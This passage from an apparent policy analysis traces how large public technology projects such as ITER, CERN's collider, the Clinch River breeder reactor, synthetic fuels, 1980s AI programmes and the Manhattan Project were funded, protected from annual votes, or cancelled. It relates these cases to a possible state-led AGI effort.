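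By the time MFTF-B was stopped, both *C* and *K* in the continuation rule, *pV* + *K* > *C*, had fallen. The remaining cost, *C*, was only that of running experiments, because almost all the construction money had been spent. That makes stopping look irrational, but the political damage from stopping, *K*, was also lower because the construction contracts were finished. The operating money had to come from a shrinking fusion budget, in which the mirror machine competed with tokamaks every year. Full funding at the start would have protected only the construction of MFTF-B, which Congress paid for anyway, not its operation.

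The scientific case for the mirror machine was also weaker than the machine's size suggests. By 1983 some fusion scientists thought mirrors were at least three years behind tokamaks. Edwin Kintner, the Energy Department official who had backed the large mirror machine, later said he wanted "these tokamak guys to have to look over their shoulders". Competition is a reasonable argument for funding a rival experiment, but it is hard to defend when budgets are being cut, because the rival is the obvious thing to drop.

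### Was it the money or the physics?

Stephen Dean, who chaired the committee behind the 1976 plan, wrote about two decades later that fusion "has been certified as ready for engineering development for more than 20 years" and that a "weak-willed government" had failed to manage and fund it. The 29% figure supports part of his claim, since a programme that receives less than a third of its planned money can't fairly be judged by the plan's dates.

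But those dates also assumed that the physics would go well. Under Plan III, good tokamak results by 1979 would have led to a demonstration plant in 1995, and disappointing results to one in 2005. If the results were worse still, the planners would have reassessed the approach without setting a date. A year before Congress declared that money was the limiting factor, GAO (1979) warned that nobody knew whether fusion would become commercially viable.

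The Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor at Princeton is a useful test because Congress did pay to build it, at a cost of $314 million. It produced its first plasma in December 1982, and the Energy Department expected it to reach breakeven, a Q of 1, in 1986. The main tritium experiments did not begin until 1993, and the machine never reached breakeven. Tight budgets explain some of the delay but probably not the shortfall in performance. Europe's larger tokamak, JET, reached a Q of only about 0.6 in 1997. By the end of the decade, Europe and Japan both had considerably larger fusion programmes than the United States, but neither had a reactor that produced net power.

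Rowberg reports that the fusion power produced in tokamaks had nevertheless risen by a factor of nearly one trillion in 30 years. The next step was a machine large enough to keep its plasma hot mainly with its own fusion energy, and no country had built one. Even if it had worked, engineers would still have had to solve hard problems, such as removing waste from the plasma and turning the heat into affordable electricity. The Office of Technology Assessment (1995), which advised Congress, expected a prototype power plant to require tens of billions of dollars in further research and facilities.

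With more money, researchers would therefore probably have learned much sooner whether large tokamaks work. It is much less likely that they would have built a commercial power plant by 2000.

### Sharing the cost

A late-1980s hearing on *Starpower*, a report by the same office, raised the option of sharing the cost with other countries. Porro's *Solitary Fusion Effort Too Costly, US Told* reported that the United States could meet its fusion goals only through "an unprecedented degree of collaboration" with Western Europe, Japan and the Soviet Union. Reagan and Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev had already endorsed joint fusion research at their 1985 summit in Geneva. That idea became ITER, a tokamak meant to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, a power gain (Q) of 10.

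At first the ITER partners agreed only to design the machine together. In 1992 House appropriators called the collaboration a model for large scientific projects. But in fiscal 1996 Congress cut the domestic fusion budget by about a third, from $373 million to $244 million, and in 1998 it told the Energy Department to leave ITER. House appropriators questioned whether the tokamak was the best technology and whether the other partners were "willing and able to meet their commitments". The partners had just postponed the construction decision by three years. The design agreement was expiring and nobody had promised to pay for construction, so the United States could leave without breaking its commitments.

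The remaining partners redesigned ITER to cost about half as much. President George W. Bush announced in January 2003 that the United States would rejoin, and China, South Korea and India also became members. Europe and Japan both wanted to host the reactor. To get the site for France, Europe agreed to support a Japanese candidate for director-general and to pass work worth about 10% of the construction costs to Japanese suppliers, according to a proposal by the Commission of the European Communities. Europe also promised €339 million for joint fusion projects in Japan.

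The seven members signed the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006) in November 2006, and it took effect in October 2007. Its terms make ITER politically hard to leave:

- Europe pays five-elevenths of the construction cost, about 45%, and the other six members pay one-eleventh each.
- Members make most of their contributions in kind, as finished components, so most of the money goes to their own companies.
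- Europe, as host, can't withdraw. The others could not give notice for the first ten years, and a member that leaves still owes its share of construction.

Contributions in kind are a form of distributive politics between countries. American legislators who vote for ITER are mostly voting for contracts with American firms and laboratories. The Super Collider offered foreign governments much less and received almost no foreign money. ITER's withdrawal terms also change the continuation rule, because if a departing member still owes its share, leaving saves it much less than *C* suggests, at least on paper.

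### What Congress did after signing

The agreement did not bind the U.S. Congress when it set the budget. For fiscal 2008, the first full budget year after the signing, the Energy Department requested $160 million for ITER. Congress provided about $11 million in a spending package passed in December 2007, and a later emergency law added some. The United States remained a member, and the other members had no practical way to make it pay.

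Funding recovered, then fluctuated for years. Congress provided $124 million for fiscal 2009, about $200 million for fiscal 2014 and $50 million for fiscal 2017, when the Department of Energy had requested $125 million. Senate appropriators proposed no money for fiscal 2016 and 2017, but the House preserved the funding. From fiscal 2020, it settled at around $240 million a year. Congress never took the United States out of ITER again, though for several years its funding decisions made withdrawal seem possible.

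Low payments became more damaging as ITER moved from manufacturing to assembly. Members can build magnets at home, but the central organization needs cash to assemble them. In 2023, the ITER Organization received €541 million in cash and €82 million in components, according to its accounts. Cash is also harder to defend in a national legislature, because it may go to workers in other countries.

### Eighteen years late

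ITER has had four main schedules since the members agreed to build it. The table uses the most often quoted cost figures, which are rough.

| Schedule | Start of operation | Deuterium–tritium experiments | Approximate construction cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2016 | Early 2020s | €5 billion |
| 2010 | 2019 | 2027 | €15 billion |
| 2016 | 2025 | 2035 | €20 billion |
| 2024 | 2034 | 2039 | A further €5 billion |

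ITER's planned start has slipped by 18 years, to 2034, but the start now planned is more ambitious than the earlier ones. Under the 2016 schedule, ITER would have produced a brief first plasma and then closed for years of further assembly. The new plan begins with a more complete machine. The start of deuterium–tritium experiments is therefore a fairer measure of the delay, and the 2024 revision pushed it back by four years.

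No one can give an exact total for ITER because of the way members contribute. The agreement credits each component at a fixed value, whatever it costs to make, and the member that makes it pays for any overrun. This protects the other members, but it also means that no single budget contains the whole cost. Auditors cited in *Brussels bets on fusion power* (Feore, 2026) put Europe's share alone at €25.8 billion as of October 2025, an increase of €4.2 billion, and doubted that the EU could finance its commitments. Their total covers a longer period than early construction estimates, so it isn't directly comparable with the €5 billion figure from 2006.

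Dividing the work to satisfy seven governments also made the machine harder to build. Europe made five of the nine sectors of the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that will hold the plasma, and South Korea made the other four. In 2022 the project acknowledged that the edges of some delivered sectors were too misshapen to weld together as planned, and that cooling pipes on the thermal shields had cracked. Workers had to remove a module they had already installed. A single manufacturer might have made similar mistakes, but ITER's managers could not simply move the work to another supplier, because the agreement had assigned each component to a particular member. Major decisions also need the members' unanimous consent.

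Assembly has gone better since the 2024 revision. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reported in July that workers had installed the sixth of the nine modules almost six months early, and Europe has now finished its last vessel sector, according to World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026). Workers installed the seventh module on 25 and 26 November, and the last two are due by mid-2027, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026). This is good evidence that the new schedule was realistic for this stage. It is weaker evidence about the 2034 date, because workers still have to weld the vessel, install its internal parts and test everything together.

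The agreement has helped ITER survive conflicts that ended other kinds of cooperation. Russia is still a member despite its invasion of Ukraine and the EU's sanctions, and Europe still relies on Russian technology for the project, according to Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026). CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, ended its cooperation with Russia in November 2024. But Russia was never a member of CERN, and CERN, unlike ITER, did not need Russian magnets to finish a machine already under construction.

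The members will have to renew their commitment before the most important experiments. The agreement lasts 35 years, until October 2042, and reserves the last five for shutting ITER down. On the present schedule, the deuterium–tritium experiments would begin in 2039, two years after the shutdown is due to start. The members can extend the agreement by up to ten years, but their council must decide unanimously at least six years before it expires, by October 2036. That deadline falls about two years after ITER is due to start up, and any one of the seven governments could block the extension.

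### How CERN paid for its collider

CERN's members pay mainly in cash, into one budget. Each country's share is based on its national income, averaged over recent years, so governments don't have to renegotiate their contributions for each machine. Advocates of a "CERN for AI" often have this model in mind. CERN's managers decide what to buy and from whom, though members watch how many contracts their companies win.

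The formula sets each member's share of the budget, but the members still argue about the total. CERN's council approved the Large Hadron Collider in December 1994. Two years later Germany, under pressure from the cost of reunification, pushed for savings, and the council cut all members' contributions by 7% to 10%. In 2001 CERN disclosed that the project needed about 850 million Swiss francs more than planned. The members refused to raise their contributions, so CERN cut other research, reduced its staff, spread the payments over more years and borrowed €300 million from the European Investment Bank.

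The collider started in September 2008, three years behind schedule, and an electrical fault damaged its magnets nine days later. It was running again by the end of 2009, and in 2012 physicists used it to discover the Higgs boson, which the Super Collider was meant to look for.

A steady income let CERN absorb the overrun without asking 20 parliaments for extra money. The United States also helped, mostly with equipment. Its contribution averaged less than 10% of the federal budget for particle physics, according to Rowberg, and Congress insisted on a matching role in managing the project. ITER's central organization has no other large programme to cut, and it can't take money from one member's components to repair another's.

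CERN also had an easier task than ITER. It was adding a machine to a working laboratory that already had a suitable tunnel and decades of experience with accelerators, whereas ITER had to create its organization, site and machine together. CERN is also easier to leave, since members can withdraw with roughly a year's notice. Spain left in 1969 and returned in 1983. Legal penalties therefore explain little of why CERN's members have kept paying for so long. A more important reason is probably that CERN gives their physicists something useful every year, while ITER's members have so far been paying for construction.

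### Private companies enter the race

Private investors had put nearly $10 billion into fusion companies by mid-2025, according to the industry's own count. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which grew out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had raised almost $3 billion of that. It is building a tokamak called SPARC, whose stronger magnets let it be much smaller than ITER, and hopes to pass breakeven years before ITER starts. Another company, Helion, has agreed to supply Microsoft with fusion electricity from 2028.

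These companies have not yet shown that governments were wrong about how difficult fusion is. As of November 2026, nobody had built a fusion reactor that generates more power than it consumes, according to nuclear-news' *Tenders opened for nuclear fusion programme* (2026). In December 2022, Livermore's National Ignition Facility got more energy from a fusion reaction than its lasers delivered to the fuel, though running the lasers took far more energy than the reaction released. The US government owns the facility and built it mainly for nuclear weapons research.

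The companies have nevertheless changed what governments want to pay for. On 2 December 2026 the European Commission set out a plan to have regulation and finance ready by 2034 so that companies can build the EU's first commercial fusion plants. The plan did not favour any one technology. France announced its own ten-year strategy in November (World Nuclear News, *France launches roadmap for fusion energy development*, 2026). Britain still plans a public reactor, and in November its fusion agency invited companies to bid for £138 million of work on it. ITER also has a project for working with private firms.

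Private investment gives legislators an argument against spending public money on a reactor that companies might build sooner. But the companies rely heavily on research that governments paid for, including decades of tokamak experiments, and they would benefit from public facilities for testing materials and producing tritium. Such facilities are smaller and cheaper than ITER, and several companies could use them even if their designs differ. If SPARC or a rival produces net energy before October 2036, a smaller, newer machine will already be running when ITER's members have to decide whether to extend the agreement.

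## Projects overtaken by the market: the breeder reactor, synthetic fuel and 1980s AI

If a private company produces net fusion energy before ITER does, physicists may still want ITER's experiments. A government project meant to supply fuel or electricity has fewer other reasons to continue when something cheaper appears. Officials forecast a shortage, choose a design to meet it and sign contracts for years of work. Then prices change or private technology advances, and the project loses its purpose while the government keeps paying for it.

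In the continuation rule, *pV* + *K* > *C*, the term that falls is *V*, the value of the finished project. For a plant that sells a product, one year of operation is worth roughly

output × (market price − running cost per unit)

Suppose a plant makes 50,000 barrels of synthetic oil a day at a running cost of $40 a barrel. With oil at $60, it earns $365 million a year towards its construction cost. With oil at $30, it loses about $183 million a year. At that price, being nearly finished does not help the project, because the plant would not be worth running even if it had cost nothing to build.

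### A reactor for a uranium shortage

Ordinary reactors run mainly on uranium-235, which makes up less than 1% of natural uranium. A breeder reactor also converts uranium-238, the common kind, into plutonium that can fuel other reactors. The Clinch River Breeder Reactor, planned for Oak Ridge, Tennessee, was supposed to demonstrate this on a large scale before uranium ran short.

The uranium shortage was a forecast by the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In 1974 it expected the country to have about 2,000 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2008, and thought American uranium could sustain less than half of that in ordinary reactors. Actual capacity in 2008 was about 100 gigawatts, according to *Fast Reactor Development in the United States* (Cochran, Feiveson and von Hippel, 2009). The forecast capacity would have produced about four times as much electricity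 as the whole country used in 2008.

The commission also assumed that within 15 years breeders would cost no more to build than ordinary reactors. In 1977 officials revised this to a permanent extra cost of 25% to 75%, which only very expensive uranium could justify. Uranium prices rose in the mid-1970s, which seemed for a time to strengthen the case for breeders, as the Heritage Foundation's *The Clinch River Folly* concedes. *Perils of Clinch River* (Science, 1982) reported that studies put the break-even uranium price at $120 to $280 a pound, while the Energy Department expected a price of $48 in 1995.

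Ordinary reactors were improving too. Department-funded research suggested that small changes to their cores could reduce uranium demand by 15%. The Reagan administration, which supported the breeder, asked Congress to cut funding for that research from $13 million to $4 million.

The government had committed to one kind of breeder, cooled by liquid sodium, well before these numbers changed. In 1972 Oak Ridge proposed spending $350 million over 11 years on a rival design that dissolved its fuel in molten salt. The commission turned it down, partly because it wanted to support fewer designs. Nobody knows whether the rival would have done better, and it too would have had to compete with cheap uranium.

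In 1971, President Nixon promised to demonstrate the breeder by 1980. *The Rise and Demise of the Clinch River Breeder Reactor* (Sokolski, 2019) recounts a story from David Freeman, a Nixon adviser. Nixon asked the commission's chairman whether the breeder would be another supersonic airliner, a commercially doubtful project that Congress was about to stop funding. The chairman said it would not, and Nixon replied that they were going ahead anyway. Freeman's account relies on his memory, and Sokolski later worked to end the breeder project, but the account fits Nixon's repeated public support for the reactor.

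#### Who paid when the cost rose

In 1973, electric utilities promised $257 million plus interest toward the breeder reactor, which was then expected to cost $699 million. The agreement fixed the utilities' contribution and made the government responsible for cost increases, so the promise was weaker evidence of commercial demand than it seemed.

The reactor's estimated cost reached $1.7 billion in 1974 and more than $4 billion in 1983, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Comparative Analysis of Alternative Financing Plans for the Clinch River Breeder Reactor* (1983). In nominal terms, the total had grown almost sixfold from the original estimate, and the federal share had grown almost ninefold, from $422 million to about $3.7 billion. By then the utilities would not have to pay for any further overruns, so their promise was little evidence of whether the industry wanted the reactor.

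Opponents used higher figures. The Heritage Foundation's *Clinch River* (1982) gave a cost of $8.8 billion, more than twenty times the original figure of $400 million. Much of the difference probably came from a GAO estimate that included $3.9 billion of interest on the money the government would borrow. Interest is a real cost, but the original figure did not include it, so the comparison exaggerates the growth.

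#### Why it survived Carter

President Carter tried to stop Clinch River in 1977. He worried that trade in plutonium would help other countries make nuclear weapons, as India had done in 1974 with material from a civilian programme. When he vetoed a bill that authorized money for the reactor, he also called the project "technically obsolete and economically unsound" and said that the expected growth in nuclear power by 2000 had fallen to a third of the 1970 estimate (U.S. Senate, *Veto—S. 1811*, 1977).

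The veto did not end the project. In June 1977 the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, had already ruled that the administration could not use the project's money to curtail it. Although Congress had never ordered anyone to build the reactor, a congressional committee had approved criteria that included finishing and operating it, and the ruling treated those criteria as part of the law. Congress then earmarked another $80 million. In his *Clinch River Breeder Reactor Statement*, Carter later complained of being "compelled to spend $15 million per month" on a reactor he opposed. Construction could not start without a licence, so the project ordered major components and put them in storage.

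The main votes, listed below, come from Voteview, the Comptroller General, and the League of Conservation Voters' *1981 Scorecard Vote* (1981) and *Clinch River Nuclear Breeder Reactor* (1982). The League, an environmental group, opposed the reactor.

| Date | Chamber | Votes to keep the project going | Votes to end or stop funding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1977 | Senate | 49 | 38 |
| July 1981 | House | 206 | 186 |
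| December 1982 | House | 196 | 217 |
| December 1982 | Senate | 49 | 48 |
| October 1983 | Senate | 40 | 56 |

President Reagan revived the licensing process in 1981. Howard Baker of Tennessee, where the reactor would be built, was now the Senate's majority leader. Sokolski writes that a majority of House members had received public works for their districts in exchange for supporting the reactor, and that others feared losing theirs. Sokolski opposed the project and doesn't list these trades, but they would help explain why members from other states protected a Tennessee reactor.

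As uranium became cheaper, supporters shifted their argument toward national security and keeping up with the French and German breeder projects, which were having financial trouble of their own by 1982.

#### The coalition that ended it

Environmental groups had opposed Clinch River for years over plutonium and safety, and fiscal conservatives joined them in the early 1980s. Sokolski, then at the Heritage Foundation, says he won over its research director by asking why the foundation supported an expensive project in the home state of Baker, whom it disliked. *Perils of Clinch River* reported a related rumour at the time, that conservatives wanted to punish Baker for a tax increase. Whatever their motives, the fiscal conservatives gave pro-nuclear Republicans a reason to vote against this reactor.

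With the one-vote win in December 1982, the project kept its funding but could make little progress, because Congress barred new permanent structures and major equipment orders. Congress also told the Energy Department to look for more private money.

Under the industry's plan, private investors would provide $825 million of the roughly $2.3 billion the government still had to pay. They wanted the government to guarantee their money and a minimum return, whether or not the reactor worked. The Congressional Budget Office calculated that the plan would cost the government almost $250 million more than paying directly, after discounting future payments. GAO's *Analysis of Studies on Alternative Financing for the Clinch River Breeder Reactor* had warned in May 1983 that the government would still carry most of the risk. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the public utility with an option to buy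 the plant, said it would not do so before 1994, according to a hearing summary from OSTI, the Energy Department's document service.

On 26 October 1983 the Senate voted 56 to 40 to set aside an amendment providing $1.5 billion for the plan. Few seats had changed hands since the previous December, so most of the lost support came from senators who had changed their minds. Sokolski also credits a department video that showed concrete exploding on contact with molten sodium, and a chart he made showing that the reactor was always seven years and at least $2.1 billion from completion. His $2.1 billion can't be the original estimate for the early 1970s, which was far lower, so he must have adjusted it. But official figures support his general point. The $2.5 billion still needed in 1983 was more than the entire 1974 estimate, though inflation explains part of that.

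The failed search for investors seems to best explain why the project lost support when it did. The forecasts had been wrong for years, and the conservative campaign had begun before the project's last win. In 1983, senators learned that private investors would join only if the government protected them from loss.

That December the Comptroller General allowed the department to close the project. The Comptroller General's *Propriety of Energy Department's terminating the Clinch River Breeder Reactor Project* (1983) explains that the contracts permitted termination if money ran short, and that Congress had designated none for fiscal 1984. About $1.7 billion had gone into a mostly complete design and a large stock of components. A separate reactor in Washington state, built to test fuel for the breeder, lost its main purpose a year after it entered service.

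### Synthetic fuel and the price of oil

Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation in 1980, after the second sharp rise in oil prices in six years. It was supposed to help companies turn coal and oil shale into fuel, mainly through loan and price guarantees. While the corporation was being set up, the government could offer similar help under amendments to the Defense Production Act, which authorized it "to meet national defense needs", according to *A Billion Here A Billion There* (1980).

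The corporation's target was 500,000 barrels a day by 1987, which the energy economist Hans Landsberg calls wholly unrealistic in Resources' *The Death of Synfuels*. Reaching it would have taken ten plants, each making 50,000 barrels a day and costing $3.5 billion to $4.5 billion. The technology was untested, and nobody had built a plant of this kind. Landsberg thinks the corporation should have aimed to learn which processes worked.

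Oil prices began to fall in mid-1982, and companies withdrew their proposals. After four years the corporation had financed only two projects, according to Time's *The Synthetic Fuels Corporation is mired in mismanagement*. Congress cut the corporation's spending authority by nearly half in 1984, and in December 1985 Reagan signed a bill to abolish the corporation in April 1986.

The slower decline in oil prices from 1982, the corporation's poor management and the administration's lack of support explain Congress's action better than the later fall to about $12 a barrel, which the Institute for Energy Research, an opponent of energy subsidies, gives as the reason. Oil reached that price in the first half of 1986, after Reagan had signed the bill. Stine also lists the poor management and the lack of support.

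The Synthetic Fuels Corporation had more legal and financial protection than most projects. The 1980 act allotted it $88 billion, with slightly less than $20 billion available immediately, and specified that it would end "in no event prior to September 1992". A later Congress passed another law that ended it sooner.

Some of the plants worked. A North Dakota plant that turned coal into gas reached commercial production in late 1984, but its private owners abandoned it in 1985 because it could not cover its costs without more aid. The Energy Department had guaranteed a $1.5 billion loan for the plant and ended up running it. Price guarantees were safer for taxpayers than loan guarantees because they cost nothing unless a plant produced fuel.

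### Machines built for thinking

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation project to build computers that could reason from stored knowledge and respond to speech. Its researchers chose logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer works out what follows. They designed special hardware to do this on many processors at once. The largest of their five models had 512 processors, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing*.

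Early publicity compared the project to the Moon landing and described it as a multibillion-dollar effort, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Fifth-Generation Computer’ Makes U.S. Debut* (1989). *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the ministry's actual spending at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million. That was about a quarter of the spending on Clinch River.

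Specialised machines were a risky choice because ordinary computers were improving quickly. Suppose a specialised machine starts ten times as fast as an ordinary one, and ordinary machines double in speed every two years. If the specialised design does not change, its advantage disappears in less than seven years. Its makers can keep redesigning it, but they have to spread the cost over a few customers, while the makers of ordinary chips can spread theirs over millions.

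By 1992 the project had missed many of its goals, and Japanese computer companies did not want its technology. The ministry offered the software free to anyone, including foreigners. A June 1992 New York Times report, reprinted in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, said that a path that had seemed wise in 1982 was now at odds with the industry's direction, and that Japan's ability to stay the course had become a liability. The project kept its political support and no legislature cut it short, so researchers could keep working on an approach that the market had moved away from.

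The project did train engineers, perhaps thousands according to the newspaper. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, thought its most valuable part was the original plan, because writing it had brought Japan's experts together and built a consensus. That was a benefit, but a consensus can also make it harder to change direction.

#### The American response

The Fifth Generation project alarmed American officials and helped DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, win support for its own programme, the Strategic Computing Initiative. The initiative ran from 1983 to 1993 and spent about $1 billion. DARPA wanted to advance chips, computer designs and AI software together, then combine them in three military demonstrations: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. Alex Roland and Philip Shiman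 tell the programme's story in *Strategic Computing* (2002).

Many AI researchers then used Lisp machines, expensive computers built to run Lisp, the field's favourite programming language. By 1987 cheaper general-purpose workstations could do much of the same work, and the market for Lisp machines collapsed. Jacob Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office that year, doubted that AI was ready for large investments and cut its funding sharply. The agency kept supporting parallel computers, and a wider federal effort in high-performance computing gradually replaced the programme.

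The self-driving vehicle followed roads at low speed but never became a useful military machine. Roland and Shiman conclude that the programme produced significant technical successes but not machine intelligence, and that its managers never managed to coordinate so many lines of research. Cheap workstations explain only part of the disappointment, because a faster computer would not have made the software intelligent. In this period DARPA also supported work on speech recognition and a Carnegie Mellon van that learned to steer with a neural network, a method much closer to modern AI than the rule-based programs that had attracted most of the attention.

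Strategic Computing was easier to redirect than Clinch River. It consisted of many research contracts, so Schwartz could end some and keep others without a vote in Congress. That flexibility saved money on weak projects, but it also meant a new office director could abandon much of the programme's original purpose.

#### One report in Britain

British AI research lost support a decade earlier, for reasons unrelated to cheaper technology. The Science Research Council, which funded much of the country's academic AI work, asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review the field. In his 1973 report, Lighthill accepted that automation and computer models of the brain were worth studying. But he thought general-purpose robots, which were supposed to connect the two, had not delivered what researchers had promised.

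His main technical objection was the "combinatorial explosion". If a program considers ten options at each of ten steps, there are 10 billion possible sequences, so a method that works on a toy problem can fail on a slightly larger one. Researchers replied that better programs would use knowledge to ignore most of the options. Public funding fell, and AI research survived at only a few British universities.

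Lighthill's report may not have been the only cause. The historian Jon Agar shows in *What is science for?* (2020) that the council had given Lighthill a preliminary steer, so the review may partly have justified doubts its officials already had. The report was still much more effective than the expert criticism of Clinch River, which Congress kept funding for years. British AI had few academics or contractors and almost no customers, so *K*, the political damage from stopping, was close to zero. The government returned to the field in 1983 with the £350 million Alvey programme, partly because of the Japanese project.

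### What has changed by 2026

The AI programmes of the 1980s aimed to create products that hardly anyone was buying. In 2026 private companies sell frontier AI to a very large market, so a state-led AGI effort is much less likely than Clinch River to fail for lack of demand.

A state-led AGI effort would be more exposed to competition than the breeder reactor was. The breeder's sponsors had years to argue about uranium forecasts, but a government AI laboratory could find within months that a company had released a better model. The American budget cycle would make it hard to respond. The president's request is due about 20 months before the fiscal year ends, so a request for particular chips or a particular training method could be out of date before the laboratory had spent the money.

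Commercial demand also gives legislators a reason to leave the work to companies, unless the government wants something the market will not supply. This might include a secure military system or research on controlling dangerous models. The government would be the customer, as it was for the bomb and the Moon landing. But officials would compare a public model with the best private one they could buy, and if the public model were much less capable, its funding would be hard to defend in the next budget.

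## Shielding a project from the yearly vote: the Manhattan Project, French nuclear power and Warp Speed

Sponsors who expect trouble in the next budget can try to insulate their project by taking its money or decisions out of the yearly vote. During the Second World War the American army hid the cost of the atomic bomb in its ordinary accounts. France left its nuclear reactors to a state-owned utility, Électricité de France (EDF), which borrowed much of the money. In 2020 Operation Warp Speed, an American crash programme, bought Covid vaccines before anyone knew whether they would work.

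| Project | What stayed out of the yearly vote | How long the shield held | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | The purpose of the money | About three years | The bombing of Hiroshima made the project public |
| French nuclear power | The utility's investment | More than 20 years | A new government closed the breeder reactor in 1997, but the ordinary reactors stayed open |
| Operation Warp Speed | Money already committed in contracts | About two years | Emergency funds ran short in 2022, and officials cancelled later research in 2025 |

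### Money hidden in army accounts

Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran wartime research, told President Roosevelt that defending the bomb before an appropriations committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy", as the historian Alex Wellerstein writes for the Federation of American Scientists. Roosevelt therefore first funded the project with money he could spend at his own discretion. After the army took over in 1942, it paid for the project from a general budget heading for its engineers, and later also from one called "Expediting Production", which sounded like money for making ordinary weapons faster.

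Congress voted on the army's money, but almost nobody voting knew that some of it was for a bomb. The secrecy also meant that nobody outside the project could monitor its cost. The original estimate, for 1942 to 1944, was about $148 million, according to Stine. Bush guessed $400 million when he asked Roosevelt to approve a larger effort. Roosevelt approved full-scale plants on the basis of Bush's December 1942 report, which itemised about $500 million, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The final cost was $2.2 billion, about fifteen times the original estimate.

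Much of the increase paid for a bigger project. Nobody knew which way of making bomb fuel would work, so the army built plants for three methods of enriching uranium and others to make plutonium. That was probably sensible in wartime, but the bomb's sponsors also never had to defend a new total on the House floor. The Super Collider's sponsors had engineering reasons for their redesign too, and Congress ended that project after its price roughly doubled in public.

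By early 1944 the project's leaders needed help from Congress to get at least $600 million for the next fiscal year. On 18 February Bush, the war secretary Henry Stimson and the army's chief of staff, General George Marshall, met Speaker Sam Rayburn and the two party leaders in the House. Stimson told them what the project had cost and what he expected the total to be. Bush described how destructive the bomb might be, and Marshall explained how it could help win the war. The three leaders promised to get the money through committee without revealing its purpose, according to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*. Four senators heard a similar briefing in June.

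Stine calls the result essentially a "blank check" from leaders who "remained completely in the dark". "Blank check" is fair, but the claim about the leaders is hard to reconcile with the counterintelligence history, in which they learned what the weapon was and roughly what it would cost. More than 500 other members of Congress did not learn either fact.

Congress approved about $800 million. In Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, Catie Edmondson, a New York Times reporter who searched the records of the floor debates, says she found no discussion of the "Expediting Production" item. She also repeats Rayburn's story of seeing one of the informed congressmen talking to a reporter. Rayburn told the reporter that a good American would not write about it, and the reporter never did.

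#### Keeping inquirers away

The Senate had set up a committee to look for this kind of spending. On 1 March 1941 the Senate unanimously approved Harry Truman's proposal to investigate defence contracts, according to the U.S. Senate Historical Office. In June 1943 Truman asked Stimson about a mysterious plant. Stimson replied that he was one of only a few people who knew its purpose, and Truman said that was all he needed to know. When his committee later decided to visit the Hanford site in Washington state, the War Department refused. Truman did not learn about the bomb until he became president in April 1945.

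Albert Engel, a Republican congressman from Michigan, was harder to satisfy. He sat on the subcommittee that wrote the army's budget and had heard rumours of waste. In February 1945 Patterson, the under secretary of war, warned Stimson of "growing restlessness and impatience" in Congress (Patterson, 1945, *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*). The project employed 120,000 people, and members were hearing about it from their constituents. Patterson had just told another subcommittee that the project had spent $1.2 billion, but had declined to answer several other questions.

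On 24 February Engel told Patterson that he would demand an investigation unless he learned more. Two friendlier Republicans suggested showing him a rough breakdown of spending on land, roads, housing and factories. Patterson advised Stimson to agree and needed an answer by Tuesday night, because the House was due to debate the money on Wednesday. Engel dropped his objection in return for a promise that he could visit part of the project. In May he and four other members of the Appropriations Committee spent two days at Oak Ridge and came back willing to support the next year's request.

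A single member of Congress could therefore still threaten the project after three years of secrecy. But Engel had little leverage except publicity, and he was unwilling to damage the war effort by going public.

Officials worried more about what would happen afterwards. On 3 March James Byrnes, who directed the Office of War Mobilization, wrote to Roosevelt that spending was approaching $2 billion without any assurance of success. He thought Congress might keep cooperating while the war lasted, but a failure would bring "relentless investigation and criticism". He suggested an outside scientific review. Legislators share the blame for a failed project if Congress openly accepted the risk. The bomb's sponsors had kept Congress out, so they would have had to answer for the $2 billion largely by themselves. Some historians think this added to the pressure to use the bomb before the war ended,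 although officials had stronger military reasons for using it.

### Priority orders and government factories

Money alone would not have been enough, because the whole war economy was short of materials. The government ranked military orders, and manufacturers had to fill higher-ranked orders first. The official history of the Manhattan Project, *General Priorities Program*, records that the project's usual rating rose from AA-3 in July 1942 to AA-1 in July 1944. Until then, orders for tanks or landing craft with a better rating could delay the bomb. The project could also use the emergency rating, AAA, when it could justify it. Because copper was scarce, the project borrowed more than 13,000 tons of silver from the Treasury for its magnets.

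The government owned the main plants, but companies built and ran them. DuPont built and ran Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. Companies therefore had little money at stake if a process failed or the government no longer needed a plant after the war. Such arrangements were also common outside the project, and the government paid for roughly two-thirds of the country's new manufacturing capacity during the war.

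Most of this mobilisation was more open to scrutiny than the bomb project. Truman's committee held hundreds of hearings on ordinary war contracts, which showed that Congress could question a wartime programme without stopping it. Officials made a separate choice to keep the bomb secret because they feared that disclosure would help Germany.

The wartime economy shrank quickly once the fighting ended. Federal defence spending fell from $83 billion in fiscal 1945 to $13 billion in fiscal 1947, and the War Production Board, which had run the priority system, closed in November 1945. In the continuation rule, *V*, the value of more weapons, had fallen sharply. *K*, the political damage from stopping, was smaller than one would expect from the number of jobs, because many workers had expected their jobs to be temporary and manufacturers wanted to return to civilian customers.

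*The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010) puts the atomic project's peak workforce at about 130,000 people. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, shut one of the uranium plants at Oak Ridge on 9 September 1945, a week after Japan signed the surrender. He put part of another on standby that month and closed one of Hanford's two plutonium separation plants.

### The 1946 handover

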